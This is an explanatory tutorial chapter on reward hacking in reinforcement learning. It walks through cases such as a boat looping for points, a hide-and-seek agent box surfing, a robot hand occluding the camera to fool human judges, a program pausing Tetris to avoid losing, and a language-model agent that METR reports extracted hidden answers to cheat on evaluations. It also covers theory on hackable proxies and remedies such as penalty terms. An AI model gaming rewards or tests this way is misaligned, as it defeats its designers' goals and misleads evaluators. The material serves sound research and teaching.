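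More training may therefore strengthen the habit, because the policy produces its own training data and almost all the new data comes from sliding. Its actions also usually become less random as training continues. To escape, the agent would have to get up by chance and then run well enough to earn more reward than sliding, before the updates made those attempts less likely. Irpan's second example is a robot arm whose initial network commanded nearly maximum force at every joint. The arm learned to spin, and to stop it would have needed several well-timed braking actions in a row.

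The cheetah's dead end was made worse by the lack of a rule ending the episode when it fell. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) notes that HalfCheetah has no such rule, unlike Walker2D, so a robot on its back can keep earning reward. Ending the episode when the body turns over removes most of the return from sliding. Mhammedi and Cohan used a similar rule for a four-legged robot in a maze, treating a flip as a failure because the robot could not recover. If the finished robot needs to get up by itself, *When to Ask for Help* (2022) offers a less strict option, where the simulator sets an overturned cheetah back on its feet only when the agent requests it.

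### What to try first

If the learning curve has been flat from the start:

1. Count how often the agent has received the main reward, leaving out any bonuses. If the answer is never, more updates on the same experience won't help.
2. Start some episodes one or two steps from success. If the agent still doesn't learn, check the observations, actions and code before adding an exploration method. OpenAI found that small details decided whether its RND agent ever left the first room. The team noticed one bug only because the critic's predictions rose and fell with suspicious regularity.
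3. If the agent does learn there, move the start back gradually or build a curriculum of easier tasks. If the simulator can't restore saved states, try imitating demonstrations first.
4. Add a novelty bonus if these options fail or aren't available. Record where the agent collects it, because a place that keeps paying after thousands of visits is probably a noisy TV.

Novelty bonuses come last because their effects are hard to predict. Irpan knew of none that worked consistently across all environments, and later results with RND support his caution.

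If the learning curve rises and then levels off early, repeating the training with the same settings and several random seeds can help show why. If some seeds do much better under the same reward, the others are probably stuck in a local optimum. The next test is to start some episodes in the middle of the wanted behaviour, for example with the cheetah already running. An agent that keeps running from there but still slides from a normal start has not learned how to get into a run, and gradually moving the starting point back may teach it. If the agent stops running even when it starts that way, the next check is whether running gets more reward than sliding under the reward as written. More randomness early in training can also help, but it has to come before the habit forms, so it usually means restarting training.

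## How agents exploit a reward, and how to recognise it

The cheetah on its back was stuck, because running would have earned more under the same reward. An agent that hacks its reward can behave just as strangely, but what it does scores higher than the intended behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of reward hacking by 2020. Grouping such cases by what the designer overlooked helps locate the fault, which may lie in the reward, the simulator, the person judging the agent or the rules for ending an episode.

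### Points that never run out

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), researchers included the game in an internal benchmark and assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

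The agent scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This is stronger evidence of reward hacking than a score above the human average, which an agent could also get by racing well. The points suit human players because they already want to win the race, so they don't need points for finishing. An agent has no such motive, so many game scores make poor rewards.

OpenAI proposed remedies but did not report fixing the agent. One was to train on human demonstrations, since most people try to finish the race, and another was to have people rate the agent's play. A third was to infer a reward from many similar games, but the agent might then wrongly assume, for example, that leaving the road never carries a large penalty.

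An agent found a second endless supply of points in Q\*bert, an Atari game in which the character hops between platforms while enemies chase it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes training the agent with an *evolution strategy*. In each round, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played an episode with each, and combined the changes from the 50 best. Unlike PPO and SAC, it has no critic or discount, but it also searches for whatever raises the score.

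One of the resulting agents collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the cycle. The researchers had let training episodes continue through several lives so that agents could learn strategies longer than one life. Ending each episode at the first death would have prevented the cycle, but also ruled out strategies where sacrificing a life is useful.

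Loops like these are still easy to produce, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar's 2026 experiments with one-way progress bonuses confirmed.

### A measure attached to the wrong thing

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The agent learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking, so they added rewards for the earlier stages. In the published version, the agent earns 0.125 per step for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. Some versions of the reward also include terms that rise smoothly as the agent gets closer to the next stage.

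During the design of these reward terms, one agent flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the lifting reward used the wrong reference point, measuring the height of the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Flipping it therefore raised the measured point without lifting the brick.

The published reward counts the brick as lifted only when it is at least 3 centimetres above the table, a height that Popov and colleagues say the brick can reach only in the gripper. Krakovna and colleagues suggest two further conditions for the finished stack. The brick's top face must be above its bottom face, and its bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. These conditions are easy to leave out because a person asked to stack two bricks would never need to be told them.

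Popov's team ran into two more failures. One agent gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another held on to it, because letting go would stop the lifting reward before the stacking reward began. If that happened under the published weights, stacking would still have earned more in total. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25 points. If letting go earns nothing for five steps but leaves the brick stacked for the other 95, it earns 95 points. But an agent that has never stacked successfully usually drops the brick when it lets go, so in its own experience holding on earns more.

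The team also trained the task without intermediate rewards, giving a reward only for stacking. When episodes started at random points along successful attempts by an already trained controller, all ten runs learned to stack within a million steps. A reward with a single term has fewer places for this kind of mistake, though the stacking condition still has to be correct.

The sideways-walking Leaper in Romeo and Bagdanov's 2026 experiments is probably a recent example of the same problem.

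### Faults in the simulator or the game

Sometimes the reward measures the right thing, but the environment allows a way of earning it that the designer did not know about. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used PPO to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. For the first 40% of each 240-step episode, the seekers cannot move and neither team earns anything. At each step after that, the hiders earn 1 if they are all out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents can grip objects and lock them in place, but the reward has no term for objects.

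After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million or so, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders began locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected no new strategies after that, but after 380 million episodes in total, or about 91 billion steps, the seekers learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

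Baker and colleagues called this *box surfing*. It works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is not touching the ground, and a box it grips moves with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. This made the game competitive again but did not fix the faulty physics.

In another exploit, hiders in rare cases picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly, according to Packt Hub's summary of the project. The final reward therefore includes a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square. The same summary describes seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* warns that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

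Chrabaszcz's team found a stranger case in Q\*bert. One agent completed the first level and then hopped between platforms in a seemingly random order. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the agent gained nearly a million points before the time limit. The researchers did not know why. The same network did this in only eight of 30 test episodes, which had slightly different starting conditions, and scored poorly in the rest.

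Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to a false assumption about the simulator's physics, and they see the bug as only one way such an assumption can fail. Software that manages real traffic could fail in the same way if its designers wrongly assumed that the road system's computers had no security flaws.

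More recent examples of the same difficulty include the bouncing machine in ARC Raiders and the Montezuma's Revenge bug that Mhammedi and Cohan had to rule out in 2026.

### A deceived judge

When a program can't measure the goal, a person can judge the agent's behaviour instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict their answers. If it assigns total rewards of r₁ and r₂ to the two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

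P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match people's choices, and the agent trains on the rewards the model assigns. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

An agent trained on human judgments can earn reward for anything that looks right to the judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators approved of clips in which the hand covered the object, and training made that position more common, so the agent did not need any concept of deception to learn this. Adding thick white lines to the scene helped people judge depth and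 fixed this particular problem.

A judge also can't penalise what the video doesn't show. Christiano and colleagues removed the usual penalty on large torques from their robot tasks because people could not see torques. A team training a physical robot this way would have to add the penalty back to the reward to protect the motors.

A reward model can be wrong even when the judgments it learns from are correct. In one Pong experiment, a program compared clips of play using the game's true score, but only clips from the start of training. Agents trained on the resulting reward model sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and played the same rally over and over. The reward model had never been trained on comparisons of better play. Christiano's team recommends collecting new comparisons throughout training, so that people can mark down new exploits as they appear.

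### Avoiding the end of an episode

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy described playfun, a program that played Nintendo games by search and did not train a policy. An earlier program had used a recording of a person playing to pick out certain numbers in the game's memory. From a saved state, playfun tried many sequences of button presses and kept the one that raised those numbers the most.

When Murphy's program playfun was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game. A reader's comment on Hackaday's *Teaching a computer to play Mario seemingly through voodoo* (2013) quotes the caption from Murphy's paper: "playfun pauses the game shortly after this and then doesn't unpause it". It probably did this because losing would have lowered the numbers it was trying to increase, while pausing kept them unchanged.

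A trained agent with a pause button could learn the same thing. Suppose it earns nothing while paused and loses 10 points at the end of a lost game. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is 10 if the agent loses now, 3.7 if it delays the loss by 100 steps, and 0 if it delays the loss forever. The simplest remedy is to remove the pause button from the available actions. A time limit may not help if the code treats it as an interruption and adds the critic's estimate of future reward, which is correct for a walking robot. Pausing until the limit would then carry no penalty. To fix this, the code would have to count an unfinished game as a loss.

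Embark's agent also avoided completing its task by stopping just short of its flag. The opposite exploit is to end the episode early. A colleague of Irpan's had an agent that did this by leaving the room.

### Scoring the intended behaviour

Jueng's test for the grid with pits, which scores the intended behaviour under the same reward, also works for exploits. If the exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour, the reward or the environment is wrong. If it scores lower, the agent is stuck.

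Take an invented boat race. Finishing takes 100 steps, pays 1 point every 10 steps and pays another 20 at the end. The boat can also circle for ever and collect 1 point every 4 steps. With γ = 0.99, finishing returns

(0.99¹⁰ + 0.99²⁰ + … + 0.99¹⁰⁰) + 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 6.0 + 7.3 = 13.3

and circling returns

0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.4

An agent that circles is therefore maximising the reward correctly, and more training will only make it better at circling. To reverse the order, the designer needs a finish bonus B large enough that

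6.0 + 0.366 × B > 24.4

which means that B must exceed about 50. The table shows how other changes affect the comparison.

| | Finishing | Circling |
|---|---|---|
| Return as written | 13.3 | 24.4 |
| Return with a limit of 100 steps | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Points without discounting, with the same limit | 30 | 25 |
| Return with a finish bonus of 60 and no limit | 28.0 | 24.4 |

The second and third rows favour different behaviours. Finishing has the higher plain sum of points per episode, which training logs often show. But the agent maximises the discounted return, which is higher for circling because most of the points for finishing come late. The test must therefore use the same discount, time limit and end conditions as the training run.

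If the agent still circles with a bonus of 60, it is stuck because it finds its first point within four steps but must complete the whole course before it discovers the bonus. The remedies for poor exploration then apply, such as starting some episodes near the finish. A bonus of 60 is also only enough to outweigh the loop that the designer has seen. A tighter loop that gave a point every two steps would return about 49, and the bonus would have to exceed about 118.

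In a real project, no one knows exactly how much the best version of the intended behaviour would earn, but it is often possible to put limits on it. A demonstration gives a lower limit, because a more skilful performance would usually earn more. A calculation may give an upper limit, for example the points for hitting every target once at top speed and then finishing. The agent's return can then fall in one of three places:

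- below the demonstration, in which case a better policy exists and the agent hasn't found it;
- above the upper limit, in which case the reward or the environment favours something other than the intended behaviour;
- between the two, in which case the designer needs a better demonstration or a tighter calculation.

The CoastRunners agent's score is above the upper limit, since no normal race can earn that much. The Atari game Seaquest probably belongs at the other end. In Chrabaszcz's experiments, most agents dived to the bottom of the sea and fired left and right until they ran out of oxygen. Surfacing for air would have given them more time to score. Chrabaszcz and colleagues judged this to be a local optimum, which was hard to leave because it already scored far more than random play.

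The Lego brick example shows why it helps to test each term of the reward as well as the total. Under the published weights, stacking earns more reward than any amount of lifting, so an agent that flips the brick would count as stuck. But if the faulty lifting term gave the same reward for a flip as for a real lift, the agent had no reason to learn to lift. A term that rewards an easier behaviour as much as the intended one is faulty, even when the total reward still favours the goal.

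When agents compete, a fair comparison of two strategies requires the designer to test both against the same saved opponent policies, because box surfing, for example, is valuable against hiders who leave boxes unlocked and nearly worthless against hiders who lock them all. The hide-and-seek reward would pass this check in one sense, because the seekers really did see the hiders. In that case, the comparison reveals a problem in the physics, which no change to the size of the reward would have corrected.

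### Other signs of an exploit

A designer has to suspect an exploit before scoring the intended behaviour. The following signs can appear in the training log or in recordings.

- *The reward rises while success stays flat.* This requires a measure of success that is not part of the reward, such as the share of races finished. Wang and colleagues' automatic checks use a version of this sign.
- *The score jumps suddenly.* The agent may have found a loophole or a real improvement, so it is worth comparing recordings from just before and just after the jump.
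- *Test scores split into two groups.* The Q\*bert agent that found the bug averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. No episode scored anywhere near that average, because about a quarter scored close to a million and the rest scored little. The next best of the three training runs averaged 16,673.
- *Episodes change length.* Many episodes that last until the time limit may mean that the agent is stalling or circling, while ever shorter ones may mean that it has learned to end them early.
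- *One term supplies nearly all the reward.* If that term was only supposed to guide the agent, it has probably replaced the task.
- *The motion looks odd on video.* *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) shows unnatural movements by a simulated hand whose policy learned without demonstrations. Odd motion doesn't prove that the agent is cheating, since the reward may simply leave out style.

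Some exploits barely change the logged metrics. When the seekers learned to surf, boxes moved only slightly more during the main part of the game. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. Baker's team concluded that reward is a poor measure of competing agents' progress, because a flat curve can mean that both sides are improving equally or that neither is improving.

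Recordings are therefore essential, but a few random ones may not be enough. The Q\*bert bug appeared in eight of 30 episodes, so someone who watched three new episodes would miss it about 39% of the time. It is better to save the highest-scoring episodes automatically and watch those first, then some random ones to see how the agent usually behaves.

### When an unexpected solution is a good one

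Some unintended solutions are clearly welcome. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Chrabaszcz's best agent opened a hole at one side and sent the ball through it, which broke many bricks with a single bounce. Krakovna and colleagues cite AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human experts and was pivotal in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They place such moves on the same spectrum as the flipped brick and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart.

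They also note that an exploit can be a good result for developers of learning algorithms. If an Atari benchmark is meant to test whether an algorithm can raise a score, an agent that discovers an unknown bug has done well. The agent could also help a studio find bugs before release, but it would be useless as a computer opponent because it stops playing the game after the first level.

A behaviour is reward hacking if it earns reward without achieving the designer's purpose in the setting where the agent will be used. It doesn't matter how clever the behaviour is or how long it took to learn. Move 37 is easy to accept because the whole purpose was to win under the rules. The boat in the lagoon fails because the researchers wanted it to race and used the score as a proxy.

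The second half of that condition is often decisive for a robot. A designer might not care whether a walker steps or slides, but a slide that depends on a simulator bug will not move a physical robot. The requirement can be looser in a game, as Embark's "magic torque" shows.

An exploit is difficult to recognise when the designer has not yet decided what matters. One of Embark's machines lifted all but two of its legs because it moved faster that way. The reward favoured this gait, but the developers rejected it because it looked wrong. A team that wanted only speed might have kept it if two legs could bear the load.

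## Why exploitable rewards are hard to rule out

The exploits described so far became known because an agent found them. Designers would rather prove before training that a reward has no exploits. Skalse and colleagues worked out when such a proof is possible, and found that it almost never is for the policies that reinforcement learning usually searches.

### Hackable and unhackable proxies

Their definition compares the true reward, which scores what the designer wants, with the proxy on which the agent trains. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

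J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is the expected return. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no two policies fit this description, the proxy is *unhackable*.

| Policy | True return | First proxy | Second proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The first proxy is hackable because switching from C to B raises its return from 2 to 3 while the true return falls from 3 to 2. The second is unhackable because a rise in its return never comes with a fall in the true return. However, it scores B and C equally, so an agent may settle for B and miss the best policy. An unhackable proxy can even be useless, as is a reward that gives every policy the same return.

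Simplifying a reward can easily make it hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot meant to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, as long as each room is either cleaned or left uncleaned, with nothing in between. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Ignoring differences in the rooms' importance may or may not make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy scores cleaning the attic and bedroom, together worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

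### Why random choices make the problem worse

The second proxy in the table is unhackable only while A, B and C are the only options. Suppose the agent can also pick one of them at random at the start of each episode. If it picks C 60% of the time and A 40%, its average true return is 2.2 and its average proxy return is 1.6. Switching from this mixture to B raises the proxy return to 2 but lowers the true return to 2, so the proxy is now hackable.

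Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can use any stochastic policy (one that assigns probabilities to actions), a proxy reward is unhackable in only two cases. Either the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same return, or both rank all policies in the same order. Potential-based shaping is an example of the second case, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

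Exploitable rewards are hard to rule out for a geometric reason. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for every state-action pair, each multiplied by how often the policy visits that pair, with later visits counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and return is a linear function of those coordinates, with the rewards as its slopes.

On a map where the true return rises towards the north and the proxy return rises towards the north-east, a step slightly south of east raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the two slopes pointed only one degree apart, a one-degree range of directions would still have this effect. The range disappears only if the slopes point exactly the same way or one of them is flat.

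Stochastic policies fill a solid region of this space, so small changes to the action probabilities can move a policy in any direction, including harmful ones. Policies that score close to the best on the proxy also fill a solid region, as do policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, so considering only one of these groups does not rule out harmful changes.

A finite set of policies is different because it consists of separate points, and there may be none in the harmful directions. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, an unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They find it by gradually turning the slope of the true reward until two policies tie, and stopping before their order reverses. The tie between B and C in the table arises this way. The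 result applies to a designer choosing among ten finished policies, but not to PPO and SAC, which adjust probabilities and so search a solid region.

### A possible hack may be harmless

The theorem does not prove that an agent will find a hack, or that the hack will do much damage. Suppose a robot has two jobs, each with a true reward of 1 per second, but the proxy gives only 0.9 per second for the second job. If the robot replaces 1.05 seconds of the second job with 1 second of the first and 0.05 seconds of idling, the proxy return rises by 0.055 and the true return falls by 0.05. This makes the proxy hackable, but few designers would mind such a small loss.

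The definition also counts policies that an agent is very unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. If such a policy existed, switching from it to one that cleans the dishes would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, so the dishwashing reward would be hackable.

They describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and call for experiments on when it happens and how serious it is. Their proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

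### When more capable agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran experiments of this kind. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling some of the cars on a highway, setting restrictions during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The faults were of three kinds:

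- *misweighting*, where the proxy measures the right qualities but gives them the wrong importance, such as too small a penalty for changing lanes;
- *ontological* faults, where it measures a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time;
- *scope* faults, where it measures only part of the environment, such as speed near one junction.

They then varied the agents' capability, mainly by changing the number of weights in their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the accuracy of the observations.

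For five of the nine rewards, larger networks lowered the true reward, and in four of these the drop was sudden. The clearest example is a highway where cars join from a side road and the agent earns reward for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down, but average commuting time also rose sharply because some passengers never reached their destinations.

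Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*. It makes small-scale tests unreliable, because the small networks' behavior did not indicate what the larger ones would do. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

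Some of the evidence is less clear-cut. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both infections and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward penalized acting before the danger was visible as politically damaging. More precise actions in the highway task and more accurate testing in the COVID task lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so these agents were not raising the proxy reward by sacrificing the true one. In Riverraid, when the penalty for jerky flying was too small, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it.

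Four rewards caused no harm as networks grew. One of them rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving while firing as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks generally flew better and passed more checkpoints, so their scores also improved.

Later work supports the idea that reward quality matters. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, including PPO and SAC. They found that how often the reward was given and how closely it matched the true objective significantly affected the frequency of hacking. They counted hacks with automatic detectors, so their frequencies depend on what those detectors recognise. Their controlled experiments varied the reward and did not test Pan's link between network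 size and sudden drops.

### Proxies that stop working under optimisation

Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. It was usually positive even where agents hacked the reward, so a designer who checked it would often have been falsely reassured.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this observation. The definition uses a *reference policy* with ordinary behavior, such as a model of human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on that proxy earns a lower true return than the reference policy.

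When people drive normally, faster highway traffic usually means shorter journeys. Drivers hardly ever stop on a side road indefinitely, so data on normal driving contain almost no information about what happens when they do. Rewarding traffic speed pushes the agent towards this rare behaviour, where faster traffic no longer means shorter journeys.

This definition is less strict than Skalse's. It excludes rewards that were never sensible and does not count every small loss as hacking. However, what counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. An agent that exploits a loophole but still does better than a poor reference policy is not hacking by this definition.

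*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for systems trained on people's preferences. It gives a theoretical example in which a reward looks predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs that people would accept.

#### A penalty for unfamiliar states

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to train on the proxy while penalising departures from the reference policy's usual states and actions. The agent maximises

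J_proxy(π) − λ√χ²

Here J is the average reward per step, with later steps discounted. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the policy's visits differ from those of the reference policy:

χ² = sum of (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

μ is the share of time the new policy spends in each state-action pair, and μ₀ is the reference policy's share. The penalty's weight is λ = σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two rewards and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy. The weight is zero when the two rewards correlate perfectly.

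Suppose a reference driver is stopped 1% of the time and moving 99% of the time, and r is 0.8. If a policy is stopped 2% of the time, χ² is about 0.01 and the penalty is 0.06σ. If the policy is stopped half the time, χ² is about 24 and the penalty is nearly 3σ, so the proxy reward would have to rise by almost three standard deviations to offset it.

Laidlaw and colleagues proved that if a policy's gain in proxy reward exceeds a penalty for departing from the reference policy, its true return is higher than the reference policy's. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes visits. The penalty is infinite for any policy that goes outside them, so the method excludes useful new behaviour along with new exploits. In some environments, even a policy that stays within them can improve on both the proxy and true rewards without its proxy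 gain ever exceeding the penalty.

#### Why action probabilities are not enough

A simpler penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. Chatbot developers commonly use one based on the KL divergence, which also limits PPO's updates. This penalty is easy to calculate, but small differences in action can add up over a long episode.

A reference policy might enter a dead end with a probability of 0.1% per step, and a new policy with a probability of 1%. The action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but after 300 steps the reference policy has entered the dead end in 26% of episodes and the new policy in 95%. A penalty on visits depends directly on the time spent in the dead end.

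In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision also looks similar to the reference policy, but the patient's glucose eventually moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true return.

The chi-squared measure is also more sensitive to extreme departures than the KL divergence. If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as the reference policy, the main term for that state is 100 in the chi-squared measure and about 4.6 in the KL divergence.

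#### Results

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on tasks involving highway traffic, the COVID outbreak, insulin, a robot watering tomatoes on a small grid, and a chatbot. In the insulin task, they trained agents to save money and used health as the true reward. Pan had done the reverse, training agents to reduce health risk with cost as the true reward.

PPO trained each policy, while a second network estimated how that policy's visits differed from the reference policy's. The table shows the median true reward across five random seeds, with both penalties using the chi-squared measure. Higher values are better.

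| | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Insulin (thousands) | Tomato grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Penalty on state and action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

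Agents trained without a penalty did far worse than the reference policy in every task, which confirms that the faulty rewards adapted from Pan's study also cause hacking in another team's experiments. The penalty on visits prevented the hacking and gave the better result in all four columns. Its advantage was small in the traffic task but large in the insulin task, where it closed about 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. In the COVID task, it closed only about 11%.

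For the chatbot, the two kinds of penalty are the same because its training treats each reply as a single action with no later states. The chi-squared version scored 16.94 and the usual KL version 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The "true" reward in this test was a larger reward model, so the scores do not directly measure what people want.

These results also use the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing that strength required the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a real project would not have the true reward. They also found that the network estimating visits was undertrained, so policies still reached some states that the reference policy never visited.

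Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw's and competitive true returns. The designer still has to choose the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to find the best value. They tried several and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen correlations ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

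### Proxies outside the reward

A training run also relies on proxies that are not rewards. Bora wanted a simulated humanoid to lift one leg, and used a curriculum that increased the target movement whenever the average joint error stayed below 0.25 radians. The hip of the leg the robot was supposed to lift missed its target by about 1 radian, but averaging over all the joints and the whole movement reduced the logged error to 0.06–0.07. The curriculum therefore advanced at every check, although the robot kept both feet on the ground.

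Test scores for agents that use a language model to carry out computer tasks can also be misleading. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 40 hours for the first estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the second, and METR considers none of the three robust.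 The first estimate would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. It tested a finished model, so the test can't establish whether a faulty training reward caused the cheating.

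## Repairing the reward

Designers can rarely rule out exploits in advance, so most repairs begin after training, when someone sees what the agent has learned. A repair can create a new fault. In 2021, Sony AI's developers made their racing agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, too timid and then too aggressive before they found a reward that worked.

### Teaching Gran Turismo Sophy to race fairly

Gran Turismo Sport is a driving simulation for the PlayStation. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used a variant of SAC to train an agent, Sophy, to compete with the world's best players. The main reward was the distance the car advanced along the track. This was enough for fast laps on an empty track, but in traffic the agent learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash.

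The developers therefore added a bonus for gaining ground on a nearby car and an equal loss when that car gained ground on Sophy. Because of the loss, Sophy would gain almost nothing by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car. But the bonus also gave the agent a reason to push other cars aside. Human referees, called stewards, penalise such contact according to the circumstances, but the signal Sophy received from the game showed only that two cars had touched, not who was to blame.

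Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes attempts to solve this problem, starting with a reward that penalised every collision. In tests against strong players at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, the agent sometimes braked near opponents or gave way to them. It lost reward even when the other driver caused the collision, so keeping its distance was safest. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained an agent with a very large penalty. That agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and then drove alone.

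The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand after talking to stewards. Sophy found loopholes in every version of the rules and hit opponents without being penalised. A week before its first public event, it rammed and blocked other cars so aggressively that the testers expected stewards to disqualify it.

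In that last week, the team switched to a sum of three penalties:

- a small fixed penalty for any contact with another car;
- a penalty for running into the back of a car, proportional to the square of the speed difference, so that a difference of 10 metres per second costs 25 times as much as one of 2;
- on the very fast Sarthe circuit, a further penalty for collisions that Sophy had probably caused, such as sideswiping a car on a straight or hitting one in the middle of a corner.

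### Why the combination worked

An invented example shows what each part contributes. Staying behind is worth 0 points, and a clean pass is worth 2 but carries a 10% risk of light contact. A shove that the blame rules fail to detect is worth 3, and ramming a car out of the way, which the rules detect, is worth 10.

| Penalty | Clean pass | Shove | Ramming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for contact the rules blame on the agent | 2 | 3 | −10 |
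| 30 for any contact | −1 | −27 | −20 |
| 5 for any contact | 1.5 | −2 | 5 |
| 5 for any contact, plus 20 if the rules blame the agent | 1.5 | −2 | −15 |
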